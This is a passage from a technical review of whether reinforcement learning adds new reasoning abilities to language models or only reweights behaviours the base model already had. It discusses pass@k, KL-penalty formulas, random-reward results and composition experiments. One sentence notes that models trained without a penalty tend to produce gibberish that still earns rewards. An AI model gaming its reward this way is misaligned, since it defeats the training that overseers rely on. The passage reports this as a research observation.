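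## The argument that reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours

Suppose that a model's written steps do lead to its answer, and that the steps are sound. A critic can still say that reinforcement learning taught the model nothing, because the base model could have written the same steps. The argument goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model itself samples.
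2. So it raises the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce.
3. So it adds no ability.

A critic who regards the base model as a pattern matcher will add that the trained model must be one too.

### The formula behind the argument

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. A correct solution earns a reward only if the model writes it, and developers typically sample 8 or 16 answers per problem in each round. A solution with a probability of one in 1,000 will appear in a group of 16 about 1.6% of the time.

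Step 2 has an exact result behind it, for recipes that include the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They try to maximize the average reward minus β times D_KL(π‖π₀), and the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y on problem x, and π* is the probability after ideal training.
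- r(x, y) is the reward.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities π have moved from the old ones. It is 0 if they are identical.
- Z(x) is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for verifiable rewards.

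Suppose the starting model solves a problem 2% of the time, right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by e⁵, or about 148, leaves the wrong answers unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. The success rate rises to 75%, or to 99.8% if β is 0.1. In this ideal case, RL only selects among answers the model could already give. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. The ratio between two right answers also stays the same, so if one was three times as common as the other before training, it still is afterwards.

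A language model gives every possible token some probability, so no answer starts with a probability of exactly zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues, whose experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) are the most often cited for the argument, acknowledge that even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct solution in an astronomically large number of tries. "Existing" therefore has to mean something like "probable enough to turn up in a realistic number of tries", and somebody has to choose what number counts as realistic.

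The formula also treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. A reward on one problem therefore changes the answers to others, including problems that were never in the training set. Step 2 makes an unstated switch from the current model in step 1 to the base model. Each round samples from the current model, which may by then be very different from the base model, so a solution too rare to find in the first round may be easy to find in the thousandth.

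### Counting tries with pass@k

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. For a set of problems, researchers average over the set.

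Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Take a test with two problems:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single try, but the base model overtakes it by the eighth.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in almost all their tests. In mathematics, they compared RL-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights against the base models. The six sets of problems ranged from grade-school questions to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-weight base model was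 about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Trained models that led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 also lost their lead. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with pictures.

In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms performed similarly. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better when enough answers were sampled at test time.

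Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a text whose tokens all have probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as its own most likely solutions.

This test covered only two problems, and perplexity is a coarse measure for this purpose. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that has a probability of one in a million under the base model and close to one under the trained model. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the solution.

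Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k above the base model's at every k, so the test can detect an expanded range. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods and suggest that larger training runs or better exploration might change it. Step 3 of the argument covers all reinforcement learning, which is more than they claim.

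### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models' scores likewise gain a lot from correct answers reached through faulty or incomplete reasoning.

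Researchers proposed a stricter measure that counts a try as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL-trained version on the ordinary measure, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter one for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 tries. The gap was clearest for the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva.

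Yue and colleagues anticipated that some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so they read some solutions themselves. On the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, it produced at least one sound chain of thought for five out of six, and the trained model did so for four out of six. This sample is too small to contradict the larger automated count. The programming results support their finding better, because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible, and the base models overtook the trained models there too. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the crossover in mathematics, but they can't explain all of it.

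Wen and colleagues also worked out when a reward for the final answer favours sound reasoning. Let p_c be the share of sampled chains that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an incorrect chain (this β has nothing to do with the penalty). With large groups, the average advantages in GRPO are

$$\text{correct chains: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\quad \text{incorrect chains: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

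where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of chains are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, correct chains get +1.46 on average and incorrect ones −0.36. Whenever α is greater than β, selection by answers is also selection for good reasoning. When a model's habits make some bad argument unusually successful, α can fall below β, and training then strengthens the bad argument.

### Choosing a better approach

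In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) identified options RL could select among by sorting models' solutions by approach, such as checking after every step or only at the end. The tasks included reaching a target number by adding and subtracting given numbers, evaluating long arithmetic expressions, and solving hard mathematics problems. They measured how well an approach worked by giving a model the beginning of a solution that used it and letting the model finish.

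After RL, the models used the more successful approaches more often. In the target-number task especially, the success rate of each approach hardly changed. Accuracy is a weighted average,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid q)=\sum_{r}\pi(r\mid q)\,P(\text{correct}\mid r,q)$$

where q is the question, r is an approach and π(r | q) is how often the model picks it. Suppose one approach works 80% of the time and another 30%. A model that picks the better one in a fifth of its attempts gets 40% right. If training raises that share to 95%, it gets 77.5% right, and neither approach has improved.

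This is good evidence that selection happens, but it isn't the whole mechanism even in these experiments, because Chen, Li and Zou found stable success rates only in some cases. Their "reasoning patterns" are also whole strategies, so a model that learns when to check its work has selected a pattern in their sense. Selecting among strategies has little to do with pattern matching in any of the narrower senses.

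### Rewards from a coin toss

The oddest evidence for the argument comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to be rewarded as a right one. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, the limit on how far one update can move a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 85% can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100%, while a token at 1% has to stop at 1.2%. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and common habits become more common.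 One such habit in this model was writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that did so rose from about 65% to over 90%, and this model's answers are more often correct when they include code.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation, that the test problems had leaked into the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

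Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions that could not have leaked into Qwen's training data. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. On five- and ten-step expressions, Qwen trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 tries by the base model. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 was recovery from a prompt format that had lowered the base model's score.

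Leakage doesn't fully explain these results, since Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They calculate that clipping alone supplies no useful learning signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt may draw out useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes strengthen.

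The headline number gives the selection argument only limited support. Some gains on familiar tests involve no learning of mathematics, and much of Qwen's gain may be recall (sense 2). But on new problems, the content of the reward mattered a great deal.

### Longer training, and the dispute in 2026

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed the negative results to short training runs. They pointed out that researchers often stop RL after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore (*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, 2025). They argued that longer training made some problems solvable that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that these gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with shapes made of letters. But Wen and colleagues note that Liu's group also saw pass@k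 fall in some cases, so longer training widened the range of problems the model could solve on some tasks and narrowed it on others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how both can happen in a single run. It starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated pass@256 is already within a trillionth of a percentage point of 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. Most standard training goes into problems like this.

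They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The results in the last column below come from a refined version of this method.

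| Test | Measure | Base model | Standard GRPO | Training focused on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | pass@1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | pass@256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The AIME figures come from 30 problems, so the base model solved 16, standard training 14 and focused training 19. A model that fails a problem in all 256 tries may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is one in 500, all 256 tries will fail 60% of the time.

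Still, the experiment exposes a gap in step 1. Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model has never sampled, but it can make that answer more probable by penalising wrong ones. When all eight answers are wrong, this method gives each a reward of −1 and makes them all less probable. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones the model has never sampled.

Other work from this year mostly supports the selection argument for short runs on small models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after RL, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the early improvement was in formatting. But another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 40.8%, which the paper counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the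 losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely, where training can reinforce a wrong approach before the model finds a right one.

Two reports from November 2026 conclude that RL only sharpens a model, though pass@k fell in one and rose in the other. If both results count as sharpening, pass@k isn't a test of it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls it "decisive" that RL sharpens and does not expand, because pass@64 for a 14-billion-weight model fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 to 19 of 30 problems. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) reach the same conclusion, although a smaller model's success rate within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also have separate evidence, which is that simple probes for reasoning mistakes worked about equally well throughout training.

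Few researchers now doubt that ordinary RL mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already reach, or that it can lose some rare ones. They still disagree about how often RL finds solutions beyond these, and about how improbable a solution must be under the base model to count as new. The experiments above used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they were far smaller than the largest RL runs.

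### Twenty steps in a row

Even if steps 1 and 2 are correct, step 3 doesn't follow, because it treats "the base model might produce this" as if it meant "the base model can do this". Lambert describes RL as turning behaviours that work only occasionally in the base model into robust ones, and that difference is very large for long tasks.

Consider a procedure with 20 steps, again assuming that errors are independent and the model never corrects one.

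| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 56% |
| 90% | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Nearly 100% |

A model that already gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time completes the whole task only about once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to be useful or to count as being able to do it. At 99% per step, the same model succeeds on about 82% of first tries. With a reward of 1, a β of about 0.065 is enough for the penalty formula to allow this entire increase.

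In practice, a model couldn't learn to solve the long problem by sampling until it found complete solutions. With 16 samples per round, it would find one about once in 65,000 rounds. But it solves two-step problems 25% of the time, which is within the range of difficulty that developers usually aim for. Training on short problems improves the individual steps, and the model then starts to solve longer problems often enough to train on them.

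Wang and colleagues tested this with invented algebraic systems, such as adding numbers written in a cipher. They trained models by RL on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that the original models had failed in all 128 tries, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. Bad luck may explain some of the original failures, but it can't explain an average that high. The models also got worse at some operations they had already mastered.

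Models complete chains of steps less often than their accuracy on single steps would predict. In *h1* (2025), a model got single steps right 82.79% of the time, so it would have got 47% of four-step chains right if errors were independent. It got 6.70% right. RL training on three-step chains raised this to 15.55%, so keeping track of a longer task seems to be a separate skill that RL can improve.

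A defender of step 3 can reply that the ability was in the steps all along and RL merely made them reliable. "Merely" is fair if the question is where the parts came from. But it is misleading about what the trained model will do, since the base model fails at the task and the trained model doesn't.

### Selecting recall, or selecting an algorithm

The penalty formula does not depend on how the model arrives at an answer. Suppose a base model adds two ten-digit numbers digit by digit, carrying correctly, in 5% of its attempts, and writes down a plausible-looking total in the rest. RL will favour the attempts that carry. It will have selected only an existing behaviour, but that behaviour is an algorithm. When Qwen's score rose on problems it could recite, RL may have selected recall. If a cue happens to give the right answer on every training problem, RL will select reliance on that cue.

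The claim that RL only selects among existing behaviours therefore doesn't settle whether the selected behaviour is pattern matching in any of the narrow senses. To find out which behaviour RL selected, researchers have to test the trained model on cases where the candidate behaviours would produce different answers, such as a cipher whose message is nonsense or a sum that nobody has written down before.

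Someone who makes this argument also can't take it for granted that the base model was just matching patterns in a narrow sense. The argument depends on the claim that base models already produce correct solutions to hard problems, with sound reasoning in most of the cases that Yue and colleagues read. If the trained model's good reasoning was already in the base model, it came from training on next-token prediction.

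## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning teaches new procedures

Outsiders who can't see a large model's training text can't tell whether RL taught it how to solve a problem or the base model had already learned the method from a web page. So researchers invent small tasks, train a model on a known set of examples, and then see what RL adds.

A model could learn a procedure it lacked and still handle new inputs only by swapping familiar fragments (sense 4). So for each experiment, we also need to know whether the test inputs were outside coverage, meaning that such swaps can't reach them.

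### Rare worked examples of parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The parity of 10110 is 1, because it has three 1s. We can find it by reading from left to right and writing down the parity after each bit, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The last value is the answer. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so no part of the string works as a surface cue.

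In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on strings of 50 bits. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training examples gave all 50 running parities, and the rest gave only the final answer. They think internet text is similar because it contains some good worked solutions to hard problems, but not many.

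After next-token training on about 12.8 million examples, the models answered correctly only about 50% of the time when they always chose the most probable token, which is no better than guessing. RL then quickly raised their accuracy to 100%, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

But the models had already learned the procedure before RL began. When the researchers sampled answers at random, about a quarter were long, and the long ones were correct. This ability didn't show when the models always chose the most probable token. Suppose a model that can't compute parity in one step has seen 100 examples, 25 with long answers and 75 with short ones. The long answers all start with the first bit of the string, since that is the parity so far. About half of the short answers also equal the first bit. So 62.5 answers start with that bit, and 37.5 of them stop there. After writing the first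 bit, the model stops, because stopping has a probability of 60%.

If p is the share of long answers, the model continues only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, so p must exceed one third. The transformers' accuracy jumped at about this value.

RL helps because long answers are right every time and short ones only half the time. In a simple version that trains the model on its own correct answers, the share of long answers after each round is

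$$p_{n+1}=\frac{p_n}{p_n+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_n)}=\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

where p_n is the share after n rounds. Starting from 25%, it goes to 40%, 57% and 73%. One round is enough to pass one third. If only 1% of the examples were long, it would take six rounds.

This is a clear case of RL selecting an existing behaviour, which here is an algorithm. The models can't be recalling answers, because there are about 10^15 strings of 50 bits and they saw roughly one in 90 million. But substitution could still explain how they handle the test strings, because each written step depends only on the parity so far and the next bit, and the long examples contain all four combinations of these many times at every position.

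Tsilivis and colleagues got similar results for multiplying two five-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from nearly 0% to 100%. The experiment failed for seven-digit numbers when only 10% of the examples showed the intermediate steps, because the model had learned nothing from those examples in pretraining that RL could strengthen.

### Why written steps add power

The parity models needed written steps because they couldn't learn to compute parity in a single pass from a reasonable number of examples. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a shallow transformer with the right weights could do this. For some other problems, a shallow transformer may be unable to compute the answer in a single pass, whatever its weights.

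A transformer can perform many operations in parallel within a layer, but its fixed number of layers limits how many it can perform in sequence, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cites the result that, without intermediate steps, transformers can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve.

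Suppose a long list of instructions repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row. Computer scientists widely conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit can work out the final order for lists of every length. A person can do it easily by writing down the order after each instruction, and a transformer can do the same in its chain of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a number of steps proportional to the length of the list is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a chain whose length grows only logarithmically with the input adds little to what a transformer can compute.

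These theorems show that a network of fixed depth can carry out a procedure of unlimited length if it writes down the intermediate results. This refutes one argument for calling language models pattern matchers, which is that their fixed depth limits the length of the procedures they can carry out. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them.

### From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))

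The parity data already contained complete solutions, whereas Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave a model only parts of solutions. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by sorting it, reversing it, removing the vowels or deleting adjacent repeated letters. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the name what it did.

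They first taught Llama 3.1 8B to apply each function separately, given only the function's name. Then they divided the functions into two groups, trained the model by RL on problems that combined two functions from one group, and tested it on the other group. For example, if one function deletes any letter that repeats the one before it and another reverses the string, applying them in that order to "tihess" gives "tihes" and then "sehit". The reward depended only on the final string.

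| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct two-function answers | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries. If RL had only made existing solutions more reliable, extra tries should have closed the gap.

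RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers and usually misread the order of the functions in the rest. After RL on two-function problems, it never ignored the combination, and most of its mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had practised the basic arithmetic for Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. After RL on the string functions but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model without the arithmetic practice failed completely.

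Most of these test problems were outside coverage, because the functions in the test group had never appeared inside a combination during training, and a swap works only between fragments that share contexts and give the same results. A few functions are duplicates (two of them repeat a string n times, for instance), so swaps might help if a pair fell into different groups. Swaps can't explain the model's success with the other functions, or with combinations of three functions after training on combinations of two. Those problems required a more general procedure, such as working from the inside outwards, whatever the functions are.

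Llama may have learned this before RL, though, because its pretraining text included computer code, which is full of nested functions. RL may then have restored a habit of reading them that the first stage of training had suppressed. This experiment is therefore stronger evidence against substitution than for the claim that RL created the procedure.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also found that skills learned through RL on Countdown carried over to problems with more numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models had persistent trouble with expressions that have most of their operations on the right-hand side.

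### When no attempt succeeds

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 40718 into 07184 and then 37184. All three models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that mixed the two, even in 64 tries. The table shows their accuracy on one try before and after the same RL training.

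| Mixed examples seen before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

Gemma improved without any mixed examples because it could occasionally solve a training problem by itself. Before RL, it had solved six of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 tries, which gave RL something to reward. The two Qwen models apparently had no such successes.

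*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same barrier with Yuan's string functions. On chains of five functions, a model trained directly by RL never produced a correct answer and so never earned a reward, even with twice as many samples. After the model was briefly trained to imitate worked chains, RL improved it steadily.

A more generous reward can also help a model start learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and used a new programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B solved none of these in 128 tries, and ordinary RL made no progress.

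The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This raised the share of fully correct programs only slightly, and progress soon stopped. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the share stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The model had found a strategy that nobody had shown it, in a language created after its pretraining.

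The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never reached a complete solution even with partial credit. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were of a similar kind. Practice at recognizing colour patterns helped, but equally hard practice at treating the colours as binary numbers did not.

This is the clearest case here of RL producing a procedure that the starting model almost never used. It is weaker evidence against substitution, because the 100 test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles. If other colours may come between the required ones, one design works for every target, and changing the colours in one working program produces a working program for another target.

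The same researchers tested unfamiliar combinations by having a model write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. They trained it on one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving container. Before RL, it almost never wrote a correct program for two complications together. Afterwards, it succeeded on several such combinations 60% to 70% of the time. This goes beyond substitution in the strict sense, because adding or removing gravity changes the ball's path. But the researchers point out that code for separate complications fits together easily, without new reasoning. The model scored near zero on tests that required a different kind of insight, such as recognizing starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path perfectly.

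Combining skills was much harder in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate skills. The models usually mastered these skills, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the training never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while RL on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them.

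### New shortcuts or a better choice of method

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) present that year's strongest result in favour of new procedures. They pretrained a transformer from scratch on an invented system of 20 letters, with rules for replacing a group of letters with one letter. For example, "ae" becomes "c", and "bc" becomes "a". During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, the ordinary solution of applying one rule at a time was too long to fit.

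The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 tries because it had started to combine rules, though pretraining had contained only single steps. For example, it would turn "bae" directly into "a", skipping "bc". These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of RL, and became more common than single steps at around 12,500 rounds.

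The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could have earned it with invalid jumps, but it made few. A second model, trained to imitate its own successful answers, made many more. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failed answers. Imitation copies every step of a successful answer, including bad steps that did no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem and makes steps that are more common in the failures less probable.

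However, substitution can almost explain the shortcut from "bae" to "a". If "ae" can replace "c", then "bae" can replace "bc", which the model already knew how to shorten. A learner could therefore reach the shortcut by substitution, even though the step itself is new.

In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, with made-up names for the operations. RL again produced shortcuts, including one that neither the examples nor the RL problems had required. The expression "X, or exactly one of Y and Y" always equals X, because the second part can't be true. The model applied this correctly in seven of nine test circuits. The variable names changed each time, so the model had to detect the general property that the two Ys were the same, whatever their name. But nine circuits is a small test, and Qwen's pretraining almost certainly included ordinary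 logic.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The task was arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, with scrambled names for the numbers. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations to carry out. Others give the operations and the result, and ask for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 gives 3, the starting number was 10, because 10 + 3 + 1 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 3.

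The researchers taught one model to work forward through the operations, another to work backward from the result, and a third to do either at random. All three got about 80% of the easier problems right. The researchers then trained each model by RL on longer problems. The model that knew both methods learned to use forward reasoning for one type of problem and backward reasoning for the other, and it reached at least 95%. The other two levelled off at around 60% and 50%. They improved only on the type of problem that suited their method, if at all, and never developed the other method, although using it would have increased their reward.

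Both experiments are convincing about their own models, but their conditions differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The shortcuts in the letter system took far longer to appear, though a training step doesn't involve the same amount of work in both experiments. The letter system also had a strict length limit, which made the old method useless on hard problems. RL is less likely to lead a model to a new method when a familiar one already earns a reward about half the time.

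The two groups agree that pretraining matters. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data so that the model saw about as many reductions, but fewer of them in a row, shortcuts developed more slowly and were rarer. RL could combine steps much more easily if the model had already seen more of them in a row during pretraining.

### Is next-token prediction to blame?

Several of these experiments found RL better than imitation at preparing a model for unfamiliar problems. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) made this claim in general terms. It compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers, on tasks that included finding a route from pictures, then changed the rules or the appearance of the scenes. Models trained by RL coped with the changes, while models trained on examples tended to keep using the old rules. Swapping fragments wouldn't help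 with a new rule if the same situation now required a different answer.

The title is too sweeping, though. The researchers had to give the models some supervised training first to make their output regular enough for RL to work. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model's solutions than after RL. The parity models also learned a fully general procedure by imitation, as long as the examples showed the intermediate steps.

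*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first stage of training. It argues that a model can get better at predicting the next token by learning superficial correlations, without learning the method that produced the text. Most text gives results and leaves out the reasoning. On this view, next-token prediction produces pattern matching in the surface-cue sense, and later RL may be unable to undo it.

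They propose using rewards from the beginning. A model would first learn to reason on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, where random attempts sometimes succeed, and then move on to natural language. It would keep its factual knowledge in a separate memory and reason over only a little text at a time, so it would have fewer accidental correlations to exploit.

One experiment tested models in two obscure programming languages, with the rules supplied in the prompt. In one language, which has only eight commands, most models rarely managed to write a program that printed a two-letter word. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL training, succeeded about two-thirds of the time, but only 1% of the time when the task was to sort five items.

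The second is a comparison of programs that play the board game Go on a small 9 × 9 board. A program trained only by RL won every game against one trained only on expert games. Against programs trained first on expert games and then by RL, it won 66% or 92% of its games, depending on how strongly a penalty held those programs to their starting behaviour.

The third is a multiple-choice task about whether two lists of numbers are at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Qwen 1.5B got 89% of the test questions right before any further training, and 93% after RL. When it was first trained to imitate bare answers and then trained with RL, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test. It had learned to answer without reasoning first, and RL didn't restore the reasoning.

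This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The Qwen result shows that imitating answers without any working can do harm, but the model that did best had also started with next-token pretraining, as had o1. In Go, the advantage shrank as the penalty got weaker, and Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty both programs could eventually play equally well. They kept it because language models without one tend to produce gibberish that still earns rewards. But Yuan and colleagues set the penalty to zero, and their model learned to combine functions.

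Finding the first success is a bigger obstacle. Go on a 9×9 board has at most 81 points to play on, and every game has a winner. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^46 tries. Han and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore want to begin with artificial tasks. They also note that reasoning may be inseparable from knowledge, since choosing a cup for very hot coffee takes both. They add that RL has to generate its own data during training, which is expensive, and that a model trained on artificial tasks might pick up habits as narrow as the ones the proposal is meant to avoid.

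In this section's other experiments, RL failed in Qu's two Qwen models because they never produced a correct combination, and the letter system needed the right kind of pretraining before shortcuts appeared. Next-token prediction seems to be a good source of the initial abilities that RL needs. Introducing RL partway through pretraining may work better than starting with rewards alone. Qu describes a 2026 study in which Bansal and colleagues tried this, and it improved their models' results both on the first try and over many tries.

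### From small tasks to large models

A small experiment can prove that something is possible. If a 4-billion-weight model can use RL to find a strategy it practically never used before, no general law prevents RL from doing this. Failures in small models are harder to generalize to larger ones. On Qu's task, a larger model might succeed occasionally before RL, as Gemma did, and could then learn from those successes.

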